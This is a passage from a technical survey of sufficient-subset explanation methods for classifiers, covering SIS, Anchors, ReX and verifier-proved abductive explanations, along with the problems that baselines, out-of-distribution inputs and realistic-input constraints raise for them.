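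This is the strongest of the three experiments because the evidence for the motifs doesn't come from the networks. It assumes, however, that the networks learned the motifs. If a network had relied on some other pattern, a subset that correctly revealed that pattern would have scored badly. Carter and colleagues argue that the networks must have learned the motifs, given how well they predict binding.

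The third experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with τ = 0.7 and a convolutional network that classifies 99.1% of test images correctly. It demonstrated uses of the method but did not compare it numerically with others. In one example, the researchers altered a 9 slightly so that the network classified it as a 4 with high confidence. The changes are hard to see, but the subsets found for the altered image contain strokes typical of a 4.

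Carter and colleagues also used the subsets to compare models of similar accuracy. A second digit classifier, a plain network without convolutions, got 98.3% of test images right. Subsets that were enough for one classifier were usually not enough for the other. The convolutional network needed a few connected strokes from a 4, while the plain network needed pixels spread across the whole digit. With the beer reviews, a convolutional network often needed only general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", while most of the subsets built around "complex aroma" came from the recurrent network. Carter and colleagues suggest that the convolutional network is worse at distinguishing praise for the aroma from praise for the beer. This difference was not visible in overall accuracy, because the convolutional network's predictions correlated with the true ratings almost as well as the recurrent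 network's (0.741 against 0.756).

### Removing pixels in batches

BackSelect is too slow for large photographs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied what very small subsets reveal about image classifiers. For this study they developed a faster version of BackSelect called Batched Gradient SIS, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of each removal.

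Let M_i be 0 if pixel i is visible and 1 if it is masked. With a baseline of zero, the model receives x_i(1 − M_i), and the slope of the score with respect to M_i is

−x_i × (slope of the score with respect to the pixel).

The method estimates how much masking a pixel would change the score by multiplying the score's slope at that pixel by the change in the pixel's value. If masking sets pixels to 0, a pixel with value 0.8 and a slope of 0.5 has an estimate of −0.4. A pixel with the same value and a slope of −0.1 has an estimate of +0.08, so the method masks the second pixel first. It masks the 100 pixels with the highest estimates, computes a new gradient, and repeats until it has masked the whole image. FindSIS then restores the batches in reverse order until the score reaches τ.

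This method uses gradients only to order the pixels, unlike the gradient-optimized masks in the previous section. The model still receives each pixel either intact or fully masked, and the final subset always passes the sufficiency test.

However, Proposition 1 no longer holds. A slope describes a tiny change, while masking moves a pixel all the way to its baseline, so the order can be wrong. The last batch restored may also contain up to 99 pixels that the decision does not need. In practice, that excess is small compared with the average subset, which for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 with τ = 0.9 was 9.14% of the image, or about 8,200 pixels.

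### Growing a rule and testing it by sampling

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses a probabilistic form of sufficiency and works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty rule and adding conditions that each fix a feature at its observed value. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", it returns the rule that "not" and "bad" are both present. To test a rule on text, the method replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. This frequency is the rule's precision, which must be at least 0.95 for the rule to count as an anchor.

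Replacing the unfixed features with random values makes it possible to build a subset by adding features one at a time. Consider again a model that outputs 1 only when two binary features both equal 1. With a baseline of zero, fixing one feature at 1 leaves the output at 0. With uniform random draws, the probability that the model outputs 1 is 1/4 with neither feature fixed, 1/2 with one fixed, and 1 with both. Each correct choice raises this probability, so the search can use the increase to decide which feature to add.

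In each round, the method has to find the best candidate rules without unnecessary model runs. It draws more samples for the candidate that looks best and for the next best until the samples show which is better, to within a set tolerance. It then keeps sampling until the results establish with confidence whether the chosen rule meets the required precision.

Keeping only one rule at a time can lead to a poor result. In the four-feature example, fixing feature 1, 2 or 4 gives the same precision, 5/8. If the search picks feature 4, its best next step is {1,4} or {2,4}, with precision 3/4, and it ends with {1,2,4}, which contains an unneeded feature. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore keep the ten best rules in every round. In this example, that retains both {1} and {2}, so the search finds {1,2}.

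The published Anchors method selects, from the rules that are precise enough, the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of random inputs a rule applies to. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code selects the shortest rule instead, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more. In practice, Anchors therefore also searches for a small sufficient subset.

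Ribeiro and colleagues value these rules because people can apply them to new cases. They asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new inputs, or to answer "I don't know". In a task about people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68.3% for students who had seen one LIME explanation. But students made predictions in only 43.1% of cases after seeing an anchor, compared with 89.2% after seeing a LIME explanation. In a second task, about rearrest after prison, accuracy was nearly the same (97.8% with anchors and 98.1% with LIME).

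Rules can also become long when the model is close to changing its decision. For one person whom the model placed in the higher income group with a probability of only 0.57, the anchor fixed nine of twelve features.

### Ranking pixels by responsibility

ReX, a tool for image classifiers, finds promising regions first and then selects pixels. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) base it on a measure of causal responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest subset-minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if there is no such set. Computing this exactly is intractable, so ReX approximates it using larger parts of the image.

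The method described in *You Only Explain Once* (2023) cuts the image into four rectangles at random and tests the classifier with every combination of them visible. In the paper's examples of the scoring, pixels get a responsibility of 1 if their part is enough by itself, and 1/5 if their part belongs to a smallest sufficient combination of five parts.

ReX then cuts each part of a successful combination into four and repeats the test. If the combination has two parts, ReX keeps one intact while dividing the other, because the classifier needs both. It stops when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility. By default, it repeats the process from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results into a map.

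ReX extracts a subset by starting from a fully masked image and restoring pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier returns its original class. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, responsibility was concentrated around the rear tyre, and the tyre alone was enough for the label "bus".

The final subset is sufficient but only approximately minimal, because a pixel restored early may become unnecessary once later ones are in place, and ReX doesn't go back to check. The search also assumes that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles, which fails if important pixels are scattered among unimportant ones. Chockler and colleagues accept that this is possible, especially in images altered to fool a classifier, but report that they do not encounter it in practice.

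Like SIS, ReX can be used to compare models. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran it on 15 image classifiers using the same photographs. The average subset ranged from 5% of the image for one version of ConvNext-V2 to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2.

### Why researchers prefer to test the model directly

Supporters stress that these methods need little from the model. SIS needs a score, and Anchors and ReX can work from the predicted class alone, but Batched Gradient SIS needs gradients. Chockler and colleagues point out that many networks in healthcare are proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect their internal calculations, and that a commercial system may output only its top class. A mask cannot be optimized by gradient in that situation, or for models without useful gradients, such as the collections of decision trees that Ribeiro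 and colleagues explained with Anchors.

None of these methods requires retraining the model or training a second one to select features. They also do not require the model to be monotone. Kelly and Chockler consider avoiding this requirement essential for image classifiers, where adding a few pixels can change the class.

Supporters also value being able to check the answer on the model itself. LIME's weights describe a simplified substitute for the model, which may be wrong. With SIS or ReX, anyone with the input, the subset and the baseline can run the model once and see whether the decision holds. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake add that this makes the result less dependent on human interpretation than scores such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features.

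That single run settles the question for only one baseline. Anchors tests many replacements, but at its usual setting a rule can qualify even if the prediction changes for one replacement in twenty.

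## The case for explanations proved by a verifier

A third group of researchers describes the model in a form that a verifier can analyze, then uses the verifier to prove that no permitted replacement of the free features changes the decision. A subset proved this way has robust sufficiency.

### From prime implicants to abductive explanations

The idea comes from the study of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. An implicant is a set of conditions on the inputs that forces the output to be 1. It is a prime implicant if dropping any condition breaks this guarantee. The four-feature classifier from the first section outputs 1 when (x1 and x2) or (x4 and not x3). It has two prime implicants: x1 = 1 with x2 = 1, and x4 = 1 with x3 = 0. Only the first is true of the input 1111. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats a prime implicant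 as a property of the whole classifier, which explains a particular decision only if it holds for that input.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants to explain classifiers that compute a probability and compare it with a threshold. In one of their examples, a classifier decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam, and good grades. The classifier admits an applicant who has all four, and this decision has three explanations. Work experience and good grades are enough, whatever the other two features are. A first application and an exam pass are also enough when combined with either work experience or good grades.

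To find these sets, the method first converts the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and always gives the same answer as the classifier. Known algorithms then extract the prime implicants from the diagram. For a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, the diagram had 630 nodes. One Republican's voting record had 30 explanations, and the shortest contained nine votes.

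The conversion is the weak point. Shih and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for the simplest Bayesian classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. Their upper bound on the diagram's size also grows exponentially with the number of features.

Later in 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues did without the diagram by writing the model as a list of constraints and using a general-purpose solver to check one candidate subset at a time. This works for any model that the solver's constraints can describe. They call the result an abductive explanation, after abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would account for it. Here the observation is the model's decision, and each assumption is that one feature has its observed value. An abductive explanation is a subset-minimal set of features with robust sufficiency, meaning that these assumptions guarantee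 the decision and no smaller set contained in them does.

### Turning sufficiency into a query

To test a subset of features, the verifier fixes them at their observed values, lets the others vary, and searches for an input for which the model predicts another class. If no such input exists, the subset is sufficient.

For example, let a network take two features, each between 0 and 1, and have two hidden neurons:

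h1 = max(0, x1 − 2x2)

h2 = max(0, 2x2 − x1).

A neuron of this kind, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with 0. Suppose class A always scores 1.5 and class B scores h1 + h2. For the input (1, 0.5), both neurons output 0, so class B scores 0 and class A wins.

Is feature 1 enough for this decision, whatever value feature 2 takes? The difficulty for a solver is the ReLU, which follows one formula when it is on and another when it is off. Ignatiev and colleagues handle this with two extra variables per neuron. For the first neuron the constraints are

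x1 − 2x2 = h1 − s1, with h1 ≥ 0 and s1 ≥ 0,

if z1 = 1 then h1 = 0, and if z1 = 0 then s1 = 0.

The variable h1 holds the positive part of the sum and s1 the negative part. The switch z1, which must be 0 or 1, forces one of them to be zero. The second neuron has the same constraints with its own variables. The query then adds

x1 = 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5.

Any solution is a counterexample, an input with x1 = 1 where B at least ties with A. If there is no solution, {1} is sufficient. Apart from the switches, everything is a linear equation or inequality, so standard software for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can solve the problem. Many networks end by converting their scores into probabilities, but the encoding can omit this step because it never changes which class scores highest.

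A verifier usually starts by computing bounds. With x1 = 1, the value x1 − 2x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does h2. B's score is therefore at most 2, which is above 1.5, so the bounds are inconclusive. They are too loose because they allow both neurons to reach 1 together, although h1 reaches 1 only at x2 = 0 and h2 only at x2 = 1.

The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If the first neuron is on, x2 is at most 0.5, so h2 is 0 and B scores at most 1. If the first neuron is off, h1 is 0 and B again scores at most 1. B can't reach 1.5 in either case, which proves that {1} is sufficient. The empty set is not sufficient, because with both features free, the input (0, 1) gives h2 = 2 and B gets the highest score.

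This combination of bounds and splitting is called branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes it as a common framework for complete verifiers, which always end with a proof or a counterexample. A verifier can also split the range of a feature, as Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) do in *Slice and Explain*. In the example, cutting the range of x2 at 0.5 settles both neurons at once.

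Splitting can be slow, because if the bounds leave k neurons undecided, there may be 2^k cases to check. In practice, verifiers run with a time limit, and some queries end without an answer.

### Removing features by proof

The standard search starts with every feature fixed, then frees the features one at a time in a chosen order, querying the verifier after each. A feature stays free if the verifier proves that the decision cannot change. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the search fixes the feature again.

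The table shows this search on the four-feature classifier for the input 1111. The feature order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and the region is all 16 inputs.

| Query | Fixed features | Free features | Verifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | counterexample 0111 | 1 stays fixed |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 2 | counterexample 1011 | 2 stays fixed |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | proved | 3 stays free |
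| 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | proved | 4 stays free |

The verifier search returns {1,2} after four queries. SIS found {4} first on the same input, but {4} is not robustly sufficient, so the verifier search cannot return it. One pass through the features is enough because the robust rule is monotone. If the search could not free a feature early on, it cannot free it later, when more of the other features vary.

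Each query must also keep the previously freed features free. In the two-feature network, the verifier can prove that freeing either feature alone is safe, yet freeing both lets B win. Boumazouza and colleagues make the general point that separate proofs about single features do not justify freeing those features together.

When a query runs out of time, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, keep the feature being tested fixed, as if the verifier had found a counterexample. The final subset is still sufficient, because the search freed no feature without proof, but it may contain features that the decision does not need. In a nine-feature example from De Palma and colleagues, the search returns features 6, 7 and 9. The verifier finds a counterexample for feature 6 and runs out of time on the other two, so only feature 6 is known to be necessary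 in that subset.

### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 rows. For each dataset, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons, and every network was at least 92% accurate. They then explained every row on a laptop, letting the free features take any value in their domain. These are the results for six of the datasets with the MILP solver.

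| Data | Features | Average subset size (range) | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 (3–11) | 0.13 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 (3–20) | 0.07 |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 (3–9) | 0.20 |
| australian | 14 | 8.79 (1–14) | 0.33 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 (13–26) | 0.85 |
| auto | 25 | 19.99 (14–25) | 0.36 |

The average subset across all 12 tables contained 60.5% of the features, and for some rows the search could not free any feature. Searching for a minimum subset took much longer and did not finish within half an hour for three of the tables.

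In the voting data, the shortest explanation for one Republican had nine votes under the Bayesian classifier of Shih and colleagues. For the same Republican, four separately trained networks gave subsets of three to five votes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that networks may generalize better. Both methods guarantee that the decision stays the same whatever the remaining votes are, so the difference in length reflects the classifiers rather than the quality of the search.

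Images were harder to explain. For networks of 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguished two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, an explanation took an average of 52.86 seconds and contained an average of 63.92% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. Another type of solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic, produced no explanation within an hour.

The pictures were also hard to interpret. The search went from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Starting with pixels far from the centre, or with dark pixels, gave different subsets, which may look more sensible to a person. None of the subsets shown for the digit 1 followed its shape exactly, partly because a 1 can fit inside a 3, so the explanation has to fix some background pixels to prevent the free ones from completing a 3.

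### From the whole domain to a radius

The subsets are this large because the rule is strict. If every free pixel can take any value, the free pixels can form almost any picture, and the fixed pixels have to rule out every picture that the network would classify differently.

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, found a more extreme version of this problem in language. Their networks receive each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar effects on the prediction tend to have similar embeddings. If free words can take any embedding, the only sufficient subset is usually the whole text. Even when each free word's embedding had to stay within a radius of 0.1 of its original value, one ten-word film review had no sufficient subset smaller than the whole review.

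They therefore restricted each free word to the smallest box containing the embeddings of the k words nearest to the original, for a chosen k. With k = 15, they found short explanations for their networks' predictions on many reviews and tweets, often centred on words that expressed the sentiment.

Huang and Marques-Silva developed a general version, which they call a distance-restricted explanation. The subset has to guarantee the decision only for inputs within a distance ε of the original. One of their examples has three real-valued features and outputs 1 when

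0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3.

For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Over the whole domain, the only sufficient subset is all three features. If feature 1 is free it can be 3, and if feature 2 or 3 is free it can be 100, and each of these changes the output to 0. Now suppose that the changes to all the features can add up to at most 1. With x1 fixed at 1, the sum x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3, which is below 4, so {1} is sufficient. (Here ε limits the total change. In most work on images it limits the change to each pixel separately.)

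Testing whether a subset is sufficient within ε is a robustness query with some features fixed. A model is robust at an input if there is no adversarial example within ε, meaning a nearby input that the model classifies differently. Researchers had already spent years building verifiers for robustness, and these can also test sufficiency if they allow fixed features and report only genuine counterexamples. To guarantee a subset-minimal answer, they must also find a counterexample whenever one exists.

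The search described above takes n robustness queries to explain an input with n features. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concludes that, apart from this factor of n, computing an explanation is as hard as deciding robustness. Any improvement in robustness verifiers therefore speeds up explanations.

Huang and Marques-Silva tried this on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each has five input features and 300 ReLU neurons, while earlier methods of this kind had been limited to about 20 neurons. They used the verifier Marabou with the radius ε set to 0.05 and 0.1, and each explanation took five queries. Explanations took longer at the larger radius because the verifier had more inputs to rule out. The test shows that the method works on networks with more neurons, but five features is very few, and the number of queries rises with the number of features.

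Within a radius ε, an abductive explanation is a set of features that, once fixed, rules out every adversarial example. It therefore shows where a small change could overturn the decision. A feature can contribute a lot to the winning score and still be absent from the explanation, if no change of up to ε to the free features can reverse the result.

### Why supporters want a proof

The main argument is that an explanation found by a heuristic can be wrong without any sign that it is. Queiroz and colleagues give the example of a network that approves a loan, with the explanation that the applicant has a job and a good loan history. This explanation implies that the network approves everyone who meets those two conditions, whatever their age or income. If the bank has only sampled some ages and incomes, the network may refuse such an applicant at a combination the bank didn't test. The bank's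 stated reason would then be false, and the sampling results would not show it.

La Malfa and colleagues measured how often this happens with Anchors, the sampling method from the previous section. They generated anchors for film reviews and tweets, then used a verifier to check whether each anchor guaranteed the prediction for every embedding in the boxes around the free words.

| Network and text | Average precision by sampling | Anchors that passed the verifier |
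|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The boxes were small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors samples from, so the researchers expected anchors with such high precision to do better. The gap is real, but it overstates the risk from ordinary text, because a box contains every point between the neighbouring embeddings and most of those points do not correspond to any word. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be inputs that nobody could write. La Malfa and colleagues also acknowledge that Anchors was not designed to give this guarantee.

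Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, report similar failures on three image datasets, where at most 25% of the subsets from Anchors and at most 22% of those from SIS were robustly sufficient within the chosen radius. Baseline and probabilistic sufficiency are therefore poor substitutes for robust sufficiency, though both methods may still pass their own tests. An SIS, for example, is only meant to preserve the decision with the baseline it was built on.

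How much these failures matter depends on how the explanation is used. If the free features vary naturally and an exception turns up once in a million cases, a sampled explanation may be good enough for someone trying to understand the model. Supporters of formal methods are mainly concerned with high-risk systems. In collision avoidance, even a rare combination of sensor readings that reverses the advice can cause an accident. An attacker can also search for the exception, so its rarity in random samples offers little protection.

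A verifier can also improve explanations from other methods. La Malfa and colleagues start from an anchor that failed and find the fewest extra words that make it robust. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the same queries can validate a heuristic explanation and remove any features it does not need.

A verifier can also detect reliance on features that should not matter. Suppose a film review mentions a director, whose name should not affect the predicted sentiment. The verifier fixes every other word and frees the name. If it finds a counterexample, every sufficient subset must include the name, because fixing all the other words is not enough. La Malfa and colleagues found such dependence on proper names in two film reviews. A search that returns one subset without the name could not settle the question under a non-monotone rule, since the name might still matter in another subset.

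### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one network, one input and one region. A proof over the whole input domain covers every input that shares the fixed values, so the explanation works as a general rule for the model. A proof within a radius ε of the original input covers only nearby inputs, and a larger change to a free feature may reverse the decision.

Retraining the network invalidates the proof, even if the data stay the same. The four networks trained on the voting data gave different subsets for the same voting record. The proof also depends on how the network is encoded as constraints. The constraints usually describe exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a decision that holds by a tiny margin in the proof could come out differently in the running system.

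A proof also does not show that the decision is correct. One network studied by La Malfa and colleagues classified the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. The explanation included the word "not", so they concluded that the network had treated it as a negative word and missed the double negation. The guarantee was as strong as for any correct prediction, and here it helped diagnose the mistake.

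Finally, unlike SIS and Anchors, these methods require the network's weights and a description of every layer in a form the verifier can handle.

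## What should stand in for the missing features

SIS replaces removed features with fixed values, Anchors replaces them with random values, and a verifier checks every value they could take within a region. The choice of replacement partly determines which subsets of features count as sufficient.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

If a search keeps 5% of a photograph and replaces the rest with grey, the classifier receives an image unlike any in its training data (an out-of-distribution input). It still returns a class, but it may be responding to the grey area as much as to the original pixels.

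People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, on unfamiliar inputs, the model's output also depends on the random numbers that training started from and on settings its designers chose. Earlier critics had argued that nobody can tell whether a drop in the score comes from the lost information or from the input being unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal find that argument too weak because, for a single trained model, the score clearly changed because the features were replaced.

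One example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with the mask token and measures how much the output changes. Every such explanation depends on the model's output when the mask token is the only input, and no training example specified what that output should be.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much the replacement matters. They trained ten copies of each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of two text-classification tasks. They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random, using five methods: inserting the mask token, making the model ignore those positions, setting the words' internal representations to zero, cutting the words out, and averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words from another language model. Each method removed the same words, so any difference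 in accuracy came from the method of removal.

The mask token and the ignored positions worked best. Zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did, and accuracy with the plausible words was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar to the model, but this is doubtful for the plausible words, which may instead lower accuracy by adding evidence for another answer.

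Image classifiers have a similar problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and ran the classifier ResNet-50 on them. With half of each image black, the model's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little to do with the original content. They call this effect missingness bias.

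The bias can make a sufficient subset too large or too small. To keep the label "flatworm", the visible pixels have to outweigh a pattern of black squares that resembles a crossword, so the subset may be larger than it would be with a neutral replacement. In a photograph of a real crossword, the black squares may supply some of the evidence for the label and make the subset too small.

A baseline also hides every feature that already has the baseline value. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so a single-removal minimal subset can never contain a black pixel. For a handwritten digit on a black background, this excludes most of the image, although the absence of ink can matter. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, used a verifier to explain why a network read a digit as 1, and the explanation included black pixels that ruled out an 8, a 5 and a 2. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues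 (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, describe a related limit in medical scans, where masking helps to locate a tumour that the classifier has detected but is less informative when the classifier has found none.

### How defenders of baselines reply

One reply is to choose a baseline that already means "missing" to the model. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, by Bassan and colleagues, gives a language model's mask token as an example. The token's good results in the experiment on removed words support this choice. But models learn the token in pretraining, when only a small share of the words in a text are masked, and testing a very small subset means masking nearly all of them.

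For models without such a token, Carter and colleagues defend replacing each missing feature with its average. They found that this changed predictions about as much as replacing the feature with random draws from its values in the data, even in neural networks, while zeros changed predictions more. The average also needs only one model run and gives the same answer every time. But the comparison doesn't show that inputs filled with averages resemble those the model was trained on, because drawing each feature separately also produces combinations of values that never occur together.

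Some models can do without a replacement value. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set, so Jain and colleagues left patches out instead of painting them black. The transformer mostly kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image gone, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. A model trained on whole images has not seen incomplete sets of patches either, so the support for this method is empirical. Built-in support for missing values does not always help. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that using it made missingness bias worse for decision-tree models on two of three medical tables.

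Another approach is to train the model on masked inputs so that they resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to the training data, with 50 to 95% of the words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six tasks. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removal made almost no difference. Jain and colleagues found that training on masked images also reduced the bias in ResNet-50.

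This training can change which subsets look sufficient. In one task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. For ordinary models, a random search found subsets of 5 to 50% of the words that raised the model's confidence by an average of 1.5 points over the full text. For the models trained on masked texts, the best subsets from the same search lowered it by 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. The change was small on the other tasks.

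Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy, and a subset found afterwards explains the new model rather than the old one. Bassan and colleagues add that random masking may hide the features that justify the label. They instead train a network to output a subset with each prediction, and mask the features outside that subset during training.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and correct its output. If z is the list of class scores, the corrected scores are

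Wz + b,

where they fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the prediction on a masked input matches the prediction on the full one. In one of their brain scans, masking irrelevant areas had changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. They measured the bias by comparing how often each class came up on masked and on full inputs. The correction often reduced this bias more than retraining did, although retraining did better on the brain scans. Accuracy on masked inputs also rose.

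The correction may make a subset look sufficient when it contains too little evidence. Some of the random masks used to fit it cover the tumour, but the correction is still trained to return "tumour" for those scans.

### Impossible inputs under the robust rule

Robust sufficiency needs no baseline, but when it is defined over the whole domain, the decision has to hold even for inputs that cannot occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, point out that if a table has columns for sex and pregnancy, its domain includes a pregnant man. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, describe a classifier that separates handwritten 0s from 1s. A few pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every image of either digit that contains them, yet not be robustly sufficient, because the remaining pixels could show part of a cat and change the answer.

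The out-of-distribution objection therefore applies to verifiers too. A baseline test uses one strange input, while a verifier searches through all of them.

Wu and colleagues consider unlimited changes unrealistic, so they let each free pixel change by at most a perturbation radius ε. They set ε to 5% of the brightness range for handwritten digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, 0.5% is about one step, which nobody would notice. When ε is small, the "removed" features are still almost fully visible, so the resulting subset may not be enough if the other pixels are hidden.

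If ε is small enough, the empty set is a valid explanation. Wu and colleagues say that there is then no meaningful explanation and that ε has to be larger. The empty set shows that no change of this size alters the decision, but it doesn't identify the features that led to the decision. Raising ε until the subset is no longer empty solves this only formally, because ε then depends on how stable the network is rather than on any change the user expects.

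A linear classifier shows how strongly ε affects the size of a minimal sufficient subset. Suppose its four features can take any value and have weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the input's score is 0.65 above the threshold. If each free feature can move by up to ε, the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the free weights, so the fixed features are sufficient if that product is below 0.65.

| ε | Largest allowed sum of free weights | Minimum sufficient subset |
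|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 13 | none |
| 0.1 | below 6.5 | {1} |
| 0.2 | below 3.25 | {1,2} |
| 0.5 | below 1.3 | {1,2,3} |
| 1 | below 0.65 | {1,2,3,4} |

Every row uses the same classifier and input. The minimum size cannot rise as ε shrinks, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one, so every subset that was sufficient remains sufficient.

A search that guarantees only a subset-minimal answer can return a larger set when ε, the most a freed feature may move, gets smaller. Suppose a decision on three features changes if feature 1 moves by more than 0.5, or if feature 1 and one of the others both move by more than 0.05. The search tries to free the features in numerical order. At ε = 1 it cannot free feature 1, so it keeps that feature fixed, frees the other two and returns {1}. At ε = 0.1 it can free feature 1, but then has to keep the other two fixed, so it returns {2,3}.

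Wu and colleagues show the effect of ε on a handwritten 0. More pixels became irrelevant as they reduced ε from 100% to 10% and then 5%, and at 1% every pixel was irrelevant. They suggest colouring each pixel by the value of ε at which it becomes irrelevant, so the reader can see the whole range instead of one setting. The user still has to decide which ε matters.

### Allowing only realistic replacements

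A middle course is to fill the gaps with realistic content. Under the probabilistic rule, this means sampling the missing features from a model of the data, given the features that remain. But a good image generator may restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. If the subset is a dog's nose, the generator may fill in the rest of the dog, and the classifier may recognise the dog from the generated part. Kelly and colleagues similarly object that generated images meant to show what would change a diagnosis may reflect the generator's behaviour rather than the classifier's.

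The robust rule can also ignore unrealistic inputs. Amir and colleagues add a detector π, which outputs 1 for a realistic input and 0 for any other. A subset S is then sufficient if, for every z,

π(x_S, z_T) = 1 implies f(x_S, z_T) = f(x).

The classifier of 0s and 1s no longer has to handle images of cats, but the guarantee now depends on the detector's accuracy. The proof may miss a real exception if the detector wrongly rejects a realistic input, and the subset may be larger than necessary if it accepts unrealistic ones. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unrealistic inputs can be harder than the original classification task.

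The restriction can also make explanations much harder to compute. A known algorithm finds a subset-minimal robust explanation for a decision tree in polynomial time, but Amir and colleagues prove that the task becomes NP-hard when a neural network determines which inputs are realistic.

The proof uses a trivial classifier that outputs 1 on the input being explained and 0 on every other input. Every other input could then be a counterexample, and the detector alone determines which ones count. Explaining even this classifier is therefore as hard as explaining a decision of the detector. Like other hardness results, this result describes the worst case, and a particular detector may be easier to handle.

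The result matters most for simple classifiers. Amir and colleagues prove that if the classifier is a neural network, adding a neural-network detector leaves the problem in the same complexity class. The verifier still has to analyse two networks instead of one, which may take longer in practice.

Cooper and Amgoud found a different problem with excluding impossible inputs. Suppose a classifier with two binary features outputs 1 exactly when feature 1 is 0, and the combination of feature 1 = 1 and feature 2 = 0 cannot occur. For the input 00, {2} is then sufficient even though the classifier never uses feature 2, because feature 1 must be 0 whenever feature 2 is.

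There can be many such explanations. In another of their examples, the classifier reads only the last of n binary features, and that feature equals 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others do. With ten features all equal to 1, the decision has 127 subset-minimal explanations. One contains only the feature the classifier reads, and each of the other 126 contains five features it ignores.

Their remedy is to compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. In the two-feature example, {1} covers 00 and 01 while {2} covers only 00, so they discard {2}. This test generally makes explanations harder to find. Cooper and Amgoud reduce the work by checking only a sample of inputs, but the explanations are then no longer guaranteed to be coherent with one another.

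Coverage cannot distinguish between two features that always have the same value in realistic inputs. If the classifier uses only one of them, explanations based on either feature cover the same inputs, so coverage rules out neither. Finding out which feature the classifier uses requires an unrealistic input in which the two differ. A method that avoids all unrealistic inputs will therefore miss some facts about the model.

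### Are causal explanations also abductive explanations?

Kelly and Chockler argue that causal explanations of image classifiers are equivalent to abductive ones. If this were true of the subsets ReX computes, a fast search that only queries the classifier would provide the same guarantee as a verifier.

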